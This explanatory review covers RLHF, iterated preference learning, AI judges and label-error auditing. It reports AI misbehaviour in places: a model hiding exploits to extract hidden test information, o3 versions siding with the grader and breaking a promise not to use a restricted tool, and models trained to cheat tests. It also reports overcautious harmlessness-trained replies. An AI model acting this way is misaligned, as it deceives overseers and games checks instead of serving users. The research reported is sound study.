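Two years later OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a base model with up to 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 requests, and ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of another 33,000 or so. The researchers called the resulting models InstructGPT.

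Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 received examples of good answers with each request. Labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the models had not merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3, but it also required paying the contractors.

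Ouyang and colleagues also tested feedback against more data. They trained one version of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two public collections of standard language tasks written as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent of the time. But these collections consist mostly of tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent.

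A GPT-3 model trained only on the contractors' written answers also did slightly better than the FLAN and T0 versions. So part of InstructGPT's lead came from training on the right kinds of request, which does not require anyone to judge a model's outputs. The comparison between InstructGPT and this model is the best available measure of what the rankings added, and InstructGPT won it about 73 per cent of the time. InstructGPT still used more human work, because it was trained on the rankings as well as the written answers.

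### Truthfulness, toxicity and social bias in InstructGPT

Preference is a broad measure, and a model can win comparisons by being better at some things while staying the same at others. Ouyang and colleagues therefore ran separate tests, with these results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 69% |
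| Toxicity score, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity score, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity score, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Winogender entropy, no instruction | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.737 |
| Winogender entropy, told to be respectful | 0.796 | 0.479 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, no instruction | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.413 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy, told to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.204 | 0.243 |

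*Truthfulness* improved most. The first row comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Trained models marked the answers. Human raters found a smaller but significant improvement, except that the smallest InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. It also hedged on plain questions, probably because labellers were instructed to reward humility about uncertain answers.

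InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the request asked for respectful language. Without that instruction the two models were equally toxic, and when told to be offensive, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Feedback had trained it to follow instructions, and during training the labellers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm.

*Social bias* did not improve. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs consist of paired sentences that differ in the group they mention. For example, one sentence calls a mechanic "he" and the other calls the mechanic "she". Bias is measured by the entropy of the model's choice between the two, which is 1 if the model gives them equal probability and 0 if it gives all the probability to one. InstructGPT scored almost the same as GPT-3 without an instruction, but it scored lower when instructed to be respectful, which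 means more bias by this measure. The measure is crude, since a model that always picked the sentence that defies the stereotype would also score 0. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the direction of the models' choices.

The way labellers work may help explain the result. A labeller who compares answers to a single request can spot an insult, but not a tendency to make mechanics male, which appears only across many answers. Most comparisons were also judged by only one contractor, so a second person had little chance to object. Later experiments have tested feedback aimed directly at social bias.

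The feedback also made GPT-3 worse at some things it could already do. In French-to-English translation, its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 38.9 to 24.2 after ordinary RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss, reaching 34.3, by mixing in some of the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. Raising the penalty for drifting from the starting model to 100 times its usual value did not reverse similar losses in a smaller model. Mixing in the original kind of text may also explain part of the bias result, because the version trained without it had lower entropy scores than GPT-3 when given no instruction.

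### Why old judgements stop fitting

Most of the rankings used to train InstructGPT were of answers from a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, so its training was close to a single round of feedback. In iterated RLHF, people judge new outputs from the latest model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes the steps in each round. The developer draws a batch of requests, has current versions of the model write two answers to each, asks which answer is better, adds the judgements to the earlier data and trains again.

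Researchers repeat the work because a reward model learns only from the answers it is trained on. Early answers are mostly mediocre, and as *RLHF Deciphered* explains, a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable at the high scores that later versions reach. Stiennon and colleagues found the same problem with ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. It agreed with labellers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the data-driven models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on those from the feedback-trained models.

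In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic updated their reward models and language models roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the new versions and chose between two replies at each turn. They clearly preferred the final models to earlier ones trained without the weekly updates, but the final models also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings.

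A second experiment removed both differences. Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first model's comparisons were all of answers from early models. The second model's were split about equally between answers from the early models, from models that wrote several answers and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and from the weekly updated models. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is the most direct evidence that repeated rounds of feedback help, because people both supplied the judgements and evaluated the result. It shows that a fixed number of judgements improves a model more when they are collected on successive models than when they all come from the first ones. The experiment covers only helpfulness and does not show how many more rounds would have been worthwhile.

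As answers improve with each round, they also become harder for the raters and the reward model to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74 per cent of the time for answers from the early models, but 67 per cent for those from the weekly updated ones. Bai and colleagues also worried about the loss of variety that the mathematics predicts, so they kept several versions of the model in use at once to collect a wider range of answers.

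### Five rounds of Llama 2

Meta used weekly batches of human judgements on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat models of the same name, describes more than 1.4 million comparisons and five successive versions. Annotators wrote a request and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest model before each round of training.

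Up to the third version, Meta trained each model only on the best answers from its immediate predecessor. The third version scored well overall but was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reports that this fixed the problem, but gives no figures. The episode fits the mathematical results on loops that learn only from their own selected outputs.

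The Llama 2 rounds are weaker evidence about the effect of repeating feedback than Anthropic's second experiment, because each version also had more data and a better reward model than the last, and Meta changed its training method along the way. Meta charted progress using its own reward models and OpenAI's GPT-4 as judges. With GPT-4 as judge, the final version beat ChatGPT in more than 60 per cent of cases. On a separate set of about 4,000 requests, which included no coding or reasoning, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model to ChatGPT in 36 per cent of cases and called a tie in 31.5 per cent, which is close to parity.

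### Fresh outputs or fresh judgements

Later experiments have compared fixed and fresh preference data under tighter controls, but often with a reward model in place of people. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) gave every method the same number of comparisons, about 77,000. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without training a separate reward model. It used all the comparisons on answers from the starting model. Their iterated version began with 25,000 comparisons and used the other 52,000 on fresh answers over three rounds.

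Despite the paper's title, the judgements in both cases came from UltraRM-13B, an existing reward model, rather than people. The same model was used to evaluate the results, and it scored the iterated version above the baseline 67 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 judged 100 requests, the iterated version won 42, lost 13 and tied 45.

A third method in the same study helps to separate the effect of new answers from that of new judgements. It used a stand-in reward model, trained on the original comparisons, to select among new answers in several steps, with no further judgements from UltraRM-13B. The average score was 2.15 for the baseline, 2.59 for this method and 2.67 for the version with new judgements. New answers alone therefore achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement. New judgements added fairly little, at least over a few rounds and with a judge as consistent as a reward model.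 Human raters change their minds and notice new faults, so the result might not apply to them.

Other work suggests the same. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which models trained on fixed data became better at telling which of two answers was preferable, but models trained on fresh data wrote better answers. Making the models larger did not close the gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead corrected the reward model to account for changes in the language model's outputs. This raised a small summarising model's win rate from 57 to 70 per cent. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the verdicts used in training and also judged the results.

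Updates do not have to be constant. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that DPO did much better with continually refreshed answers than with fixed data, but that refreshing them occasionally worked nearly as well. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) generated new answers only where they seemed likely to teach the model something. On three chat benchmarks, it beat methods that always generate new answers, and it took about half the time of continually refreshed DPO.

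Carelessly mixing old and new data can harm a model. In *AIR* (2025), the preferred answer in each training pair always came from another source and the rejected one always came from the model itself. Performance collapsed because the training lowered the probability of everything the model would naturally write. Even with fresh data, a judge can choose only among the answers the model produces, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes.

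### AI judges in place of people

The use of reward models as stand-ins raises the question of whether people need to judge at all. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the best-known form of AI feedback, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model first writes answers, criticises them against a list of principles and revises them. It then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge creates preference data by picking the better answer in each pair. People still choose the principles but no longer read each answer.

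*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports that Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback directly in 2023 and found that they produced models of comparable quality. This is a strong result for AI feedback, which costs far less. But it concerns average quality, and an AI judge can do well on average while misjudging particular people or kinds of request.

Llama 2 tested how often two automatic judges, GPT-4 and Meta's own reward model, agreed with human annotators about which of two answers was more helpful. GPT-4 matched the annotators' choices 58.6 per cent of the time, while the reward model, which had learned from earlier human comparisons, matched them 63.2 per cent of the time. Many of the pairs were nearly tied, but when annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the reward model picked it in 81 per cent of cases.

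Predicting one person's taste is harder still. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive model, some of a buyer's choices between pairs of descriptions and had it predict the rest. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time and beat chance for 79 per cent of the people. The paper describes this as good enough for preliminary checks but too low to replace human evaluation. Stronger models may do better.

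An AI judge's biases do not average out over more verdicts. If it chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time, a million verdicts will only give a more precise estimate of that bias. Even something as trivial as the order of the answers can bias a judge. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever summary came first, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* showed it each pair in both orders when scoring results.

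A small number of human judgements can reveal this kind of error. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) used human comparisons to estimate and correct the bias in a larger set of AI comparisons, and got better results than by pooling the two. Using human judgements to calibrate AI ones takes far fewer people than having humans judge everything.

### Rewards that a program can check

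Some tasks can be scored without human judgement. A program can run tests on a piece of code or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, and the result becomes the reward. These checks are easy to repeat and avoid the fatigue and susceptibility to flattery that can affect human raters. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety research company Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write that leading laboratories are massively expanding reinforcement learning and train their models extensively on coding. Because code can be checked automatically, more reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean more human feedback.

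Automatic checks and human judgements improve different things. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained models on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Training on only one kind helped little with the other and sometimes worsened performance on it, but training on one and then the other led to large improvements. So a test suite can replace a human in judging whether code runs, but training with it does little to make a model's explanations clearer.

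Automatic measures of quality have a poorer record. Stiennon and colleagues had a model write many summaries and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or their reward model. Selection by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selection by the reward model. ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, which is only loosely related to how good the summary is.

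Even a well-chosen test covers only part of what a developer wants. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for Sol than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A human reader might have objected to the method despite the good score.

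### When the score rises and quality falls

Human feedback has a version of the same problem, called reward hacking. When RLHF trains too hard against a reward model, the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising models against an early reward model, with a progressively weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the results with the Reddit users' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries. Further training made them worse even though the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were the ones people liked less. The final reward models still had a weakness that training could exploit. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version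 higher only 63 per cent of the time, while other human raters preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

The way a developer asks for feedback can also lead to over-optimisation. To make their assistant harmless, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke it and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a good reply to a difficult request. Models learned to give exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest unhappiness. They scored extremely well on harmlessness but were not very helpful. The researchers partly solved this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

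Fresh data should delay the decline, since new verdicts can expose the answers that the old reward model overrated. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), models trained on a fixed set of preferences improved and then got worse, while models trained on preferences between their own new answers were more stable. Meta checked Llama 2 for over-optimisation by scoring it with a second reward model trained on public data. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. This check would miss any fault that both reward models shared, such as a bias towards long answers.

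### Models that aim at the grader

A model can over-optimise without representing the process that scores it, known as the grader. Højmark and colleagues investigated whether training can also produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. This is usually impossible to tell from behaviour alone, because a model that aims to do what the developer wants and one that aims to do what the grader rewards act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

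The experiment tests whether changing a model's beliefs changes its behaviour. Researchers wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code while users prefer the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. In both cases, a model that serves users should write in the style they supposedly prefer, while a model that serves the grader should write in the style it supposedly rewards. The two preferences must conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing.

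They applied this to several versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership and didn't mention the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

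In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Højmark and colleagues report a similar pattern in their shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), for a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports.

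To check the method, they trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time. It also found a much stronger tendency to please the grader in a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, with the gap in behaviour rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

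The o3 results come from a single run and from versions without the safety training that a released model receives. The fictional documents may also have favoured the grader in a way the researchers did not notice. The grader in the coding-style documents was an automatic code checker, so the study does not show that human feedback has the same effect. But its definition of a grader includes a reward model, and a chatbot could in principle learn to aim at what raters approve of. More feedback of the same kind might not correct such a model, because when raters marked down a bad answer, it could learn only that such answers lose points and still behave differently wherever it predicted that nobody would check.

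## Correcting faulty data: human review against automatic cleaning

In the experiments described so far, people judged what a model produced. People can also check the data a model learns from, or the answer keys developers test it with. A dataset can hold millions of labels, and software can search for incorrect labels too, so developers have to decide which part of the work needs people.

### How auditors count wrong labels

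An auditor finds wrong labels by comparing them with better answers, so the count depends on where those answers come from. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspect labels in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. They showed flagged items to five crowd workers each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels failed this test. Error rates averaged 3.3 per cent across the datasets and ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to 10 per cent for a collection of doodles. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm passed.

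ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers still use to compare image classifiers. Northcutt and colleagues found that 5.8 per cent of its 50,000 validation labels were wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough audit. Seven trained annotators studied groups of related classes, then relabelled every photograph with suggestions from models. They judged about 12 per cent of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one that put the error rate at 15.7 per cent, and found that the two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of the photographs.

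Many of ImageNet's errors come from what its first annotators were asked to do. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), they saw one proposed label at a time and judged only whether it was valid for the image, without being asked to suggest a better one.

Recent audits of language-model benchmarks rely more on models to decide which answers are correct. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They looked for questions that strong models get "wrong" more often than weak ones do, which suggests a faulty answer key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 per cent had a wrong key, according to GPT-5.4, which weighed several other models' judgements. In one question, the reply marked as better claimed that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. Some errors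 came from older datasets that the benchmark's makers had copied without checking.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit in which a model reviewed each of 1,047 medical answers five times. The model flagged 27 per cent of them as faulty in at least four of the five reviews. Doctors agreed with the model in all seven of their reviews, which is encouraging, but seven is a very small sample. If only two-thirds of the flags were right, doctors would still agree with seven in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

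### Wrong answers and differences of opinion

Some labels are factually wrong. One ImageNet photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and identified the snake as a sidewinder. Other labels are disputed because no single answer is right. When Northcutt and colleagues' crowd workers rejected an ImageNet label, a majority agreed on the algorithm's replacement only about half the time. For film reviews labelled positive or negative, three-quarters of the rejected labels had no majority for either answer.

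Preference data consist largely of such judgements, so estimates of their "error rate" vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise makes up 1.4 per cent of the choices in one public dataset, 48 per cent in another called SHP, and 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, which holds the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. If 48 per cent of choices between two answers really were mistakes, the data would be barely better than coin tosses. Much of this "noise" is probably disagreement between the labellers and the method that checked them.

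*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows that the number of confirmed label errors depends heavily on the judge. Its automatic audit flagged 450 of the 8,552 comparisons in HH-RLHF's test portion, and three language models then checked them. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors, at least two of the models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Changing a label when the judges disagree just replaces one opinion with another.

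### Active learning

Active learning is a way of choosing which unlabelled examples people should label next. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, used it to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first trained a classifier on 30 labelled comments. The classifier then estimated the probability that each remaining comment was hostile, and the researchers supplied human labels for the 50 comments it was least sure about, such as those with a probability near 50 per cent. They then retrained it on all the labels so far. After ten of these rounds, they had 530 labelled comments.

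None of the four selection rules the researchers tried reliably beat choosing comments at random. They attribute this to a language model having already removed the off-topic comments, so even a random choice was usually informative. Active learning based on uncertainty also misses the kinds of comment that a classifier is confidently wrong about, because it selects only comments the classifier is unsure of.

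*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) applies the same idea to existing labels. Its method sends clearly wrong labels to people first and leaves ambiguous cases for later, because these need more votes to reach a majority and so use up the budget faster.

### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues found their suspect labels with confident learning, a method set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It works as follows:

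1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and have it predict the labels of the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives each example a set of probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average becomes the threshold for counting any example as a likely member of the class.
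3. Count how many examples with each label pass the threshold for a different class, and use the counts to estimate what share of all labels is wrong.
4. For each example, subtract the probability of the most likely other class from the probability of the given label. Flag the examples with the lowest results, up to the estimated number of errors.

Suppose a photograph is labelled "cheetah", but the model gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.05 and "tiger" 0.90. The difference is −0.85, so this photograph would be among the first flagged.

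The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the class, but it also depends on the example. It wrongly flagged a picture of an aeroplane taken from inside the cockpit, because few pictures of aeroplanes look like that. It also raises many false alarms when most labels are right. In CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the retraining experiments above, crowd workers confirmed only 54 of 275 flags.

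*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a newer method, which finds wrong labels by inspecting a model that has already memorised its training labels. On a noisy version of CIFAR-10, at least 93 per cent of the labels it flagged were wrong. But it underestimated the share of wrong labels, giving figures between 54 and 96 per cent of the true one, and most of the wrong labels it missed involved classes that are easy to confuse.

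Even combining many models' predictions cannot fully separate wrong labels from hard examples. Guo examined the 1,892 ImageNet photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Among those with a clear result from the relabelling, 61 per cent had a wrong label. The rest were labelled correctly, though many showed several objects.

### Automatic filtering of large collections

Filtering removes material from a collection without anyone reading most of it. Hakimi and colleagues began with 467,660 TikTok comments. Simple programs removed duplicates, comments with no real content, and comments not in German, leaving 277,902. A language model then kept only the 25,974 that discussed immigration. Developers filter web text in similar stages before training language models on it, often adding a classifier that scores each page for quality.

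Filtering can discard relevant comments without anyone noticing. Hakimi and colleagues used a second language model to check 500 of the rejected comments, and it identified none about immigration. With a sample of that size, up to about 0.6 per cent of the 252,000 rejected comments, or some 1,500, could still have been about immigration. The second model could also have missed the same kinds of comment as the first.

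Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered preference data on a much larger scale, keeping 26 million of 40 million comparisons. One of their automatic filters kept a comparison only if its recorded choice agreed with a reward model trained on human-verified labels and with either a group of language models or a second reward model. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve the initial model, while adding filtered ones did.

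### Why less review can leave fewer errors

Reviewers make mistakes too, so more review is not always better. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong. A reviewer fixes 95 per cent of the errors they see but spoils 2 per cent of the correct labels. An automatic method flags 800 labels, 400 of which are wrong.

| Method | Labels reviewed | Old errors left | New errors | Total errors |
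|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 25 | 190 | 215 |
| Review the 800 flagged labels | 800 | 120 | 8 | 128 |
| Review 800 labels chosen at random | 800 | 462 | 15 | 477 |
| Delete the 800 flagged labels | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 (in 9,200 labels) |

Reviewing only the flagged labels takes about a twelfth of the work of reviewing every label and leaves 87 fewer errors. Only 100 of the 9,200 unflagged labels are wrong, so reviewing them would fix 95 errors but create 182. With this reviewer, checking a batch helps only if more than about 2.1 per cent of its labels are wrong. The error rate is 50 per cent among the flagged labels and 1.1 per cent among the rest.

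The result reverses if the reviewer is more careful and spoils only 0.5 per cent of correct labels: a full review then leaves about 73 errors, while a review of the flagged labels leaves 122. It also reverses if the flagging is poor. If only 300 of the 800 flagged labels are wrong, reviewing them leaves 225 errors, 10 more than a full review. Reviewers would spoil fewer correct labels if a second reviewer had to agree to each change, but this adds work.

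Deleting the flagged labels leaves the fewest errors and needs no reviewer. But it also removes 400 correct labels, and Guo's results suggest that many of these would belong to hard or unusual examples, which a model may have few other chances to learn from.

A small random check can show whether a full review is worthwhile. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) used a dataset of 301,353 words from news articles, in which 1.2 per cent of the labels were wrong. Its methods typically needed fewer than 300 checks to estimate that rate to the desired precision. Because the rate is below the 2.1 per cent threshold, the reviewer in the example would make this dataset worse by checking all of it.

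### Comparisons at equal cost

*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared human rechecking with automatic correction on a fixed budget of 12,000 annotations. It simulated annotators by drawing from labels that several people had already given each example. The automatic methods adjust training to allow for likely mistakes, for instance by estimating how often annotators confuse one label with another. The table shows average scores across models of different sizes, using the best automatic method for each task.

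| Use of the 12,000 annotations | Offensive language | Logical inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 12,000 examples once | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| Label 4,000 examples three times and take the majority | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| Label 12,000 once, then correct automatically | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.4 | 28.6 |
| Label 10,000 once, then get two more labels for 1,000 suspect ones | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

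Collecting three labels for every example did worst on all four tasks, because it left the model with a third as many examples. Rechecking the suspect labels beat labelling everything once by less than one point, which is small given how much the scores varied between training runs. Rechecking did better than automatic correction on the two harder tasks and slightly worse on the other two. The choice of what to recheck mattered, because rechecking random examples gave one of the models lower scores on every task than rechecking nothing.

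### Language models as relabellers

Language models have made labels far cheaper. In the TikTok study, people labelled 3,800 comments for $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 for $28. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. Three of the four did better with GPT-5.2's labels. One classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.77 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.73 with the human ones. It was 0.70 with 530 human labels chosen by active learning, which cost $44. When both sources supplied 3,800 labels, three of the classifiers did about equally well with either, so most of GPT-5.2's advantage came from the number of labels.

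The advantage depended on how the researchers asked. They asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When they used a single question, GPT-5.2 labelled 30 per cent of the comments hostile, rather than 22 per cent. Even with two questions, it labelled far more comments about border control hostile than people did.

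Liu and colleagues got a very different result with preference data. Filtering by language models alone raised their reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, whereas human filtering raised it by 2.3, though the costs of the two methods were not matched. In a further test, reviewers who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Reviewers who also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2, so most of the benefit came from these guidelines and tools.

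Errors in the benchmarks make these scores harder to interpret. Land and Bikel found that one of the finished Skywork models matched 78 per cent of the wrong answer keys they had detected, compared with 38 per cent for similar models. Its training data may have contained the same errors, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks.

Automatic cleaning of preference data can work without new human labels. Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. The trained model's average score rose on all four when they removed comparisons that a majority of six reward models disputed, but fell on all four when a single language model reversed the choices it disagreed with. Liu and colleagues, however, improved their results by reversing choices that their more elaborate filter had rejected. Yeh and Li measured success with a reward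 model and GPT-4o, so their results show that cleaning brings a model closer to what other models prefer, which may differ from what people prefer.

### Combining people and models

*Self-Train, Then Buy*, a 2026 study, tested whether starting with a language model's labels and then adding human ones helped hate-speech classifiers adapt to a new dataset. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. The best methods without any new human labels reached an average of 0.88. Training on human labels alone took about 2,000 labels to match that, while the combined approach took between 200 and 800, although this range counts only the best of several combinations. With randomly chosen posts, the advantage was much smaller. On the two dataset pairs where human labels alone overtook the automatic methods, they needed 600 and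 1,000 labels, compared with 600 and 800 for the combination.

Other combinations send only the difficult items to a more expensive source. In one test on mathematics problems, *HyPAC* (2026) cost 78.5 per cent less than using the expert source for everything and kept the error rate below 5 per cent. Such methods depend on knowing which items are difficult. In the TikTok study, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90 per cent confident in 11 to 30 per cent of their mistakes, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for those trained on human labels. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence cases would miss these mistakes. *ACT as Human* (2025) selects items for human review at random, with a higher chance for those a second model rates as risky, so a person may still see items rated low-risk.

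Reviewers may also perform worse when they can see a model's answer. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites research in which people who saw a language model's label tended to defer to it, felt more confident and worked no faster. In the invented example, this would lower the share of errors that the reviewer fixes. The paper proposes showing reviewers two conflicting answers so that they have to choose. But deferring is not always a mistake. Volkov and colleagues describe a test on difficult photographs where GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators reconsidered, they adopted the model's answer, at least in part, about half the time.

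### Faults that label review misses

All these methods check the examples in a dataset, but some of the worst faults lie in what it leaves out. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care, farming and conservation in India, the United States and Africa. They coined the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems later, and 92 per cent of the interviewees had experienced at least one. The figure is based on the interviewees' own accounts, and the researchers recruited them partly through personal contacts, so it is not an estimate for AI projects in general.

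A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike. After its release, wildlife patrollers said that the predicted places were wrong, and the team learned that most poaching attacks had never entered the data. The model would have failed even if every recorded attack had been labelled perfectly. Following its predictions could have drawn patrols away from the places where poachers were active. Another interviewee asked whether a medical model could work everywhere if 90 per cent of its data came from a single hospital. Models for detecting eye disease that were trained on spotless images failed on images with specks of dust.

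Confident learning would not have found these gaps, because it can detect wrong labels only on examples already in the data. Active learning can choose only from examples already collected. The patrollers found the fault because they knew the area and could compare the predictions with what happened there, but their feedback came only after the release. The interviewees said that problems caused by changing conditions in the field could take two or three years to appear, and that teams mostly waited until a model was failing to consult subject experts.

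An interviewee who worked on insurance estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of past claims decisions were wrong, but said that two people could reasonably disagree about whether to accept a claim and that nobody could go back and correct the records. More review might therefore not resolve the problem.

People also caused some of the cascades. Health workers, patrollers and farmers often collected data on top of their normal jobs, without adequate pay or an explanation of what the data were for. On one wildlife project, data collectors forgot to reset a GPS app, so it recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless. A few field workers made up data. One health-care team in India showed its data collectors the quality of their entries as they worked, and reported that quality improved.

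## Controlled experiments on social bias

Social bias often appears only across many answers, so researchers compare how a model treats different groups before and after training. InstructGPT showed no improvement on such tests, but later experiments have used preference data that people created specifically to make models less harmful.

### How researchers measure social bias

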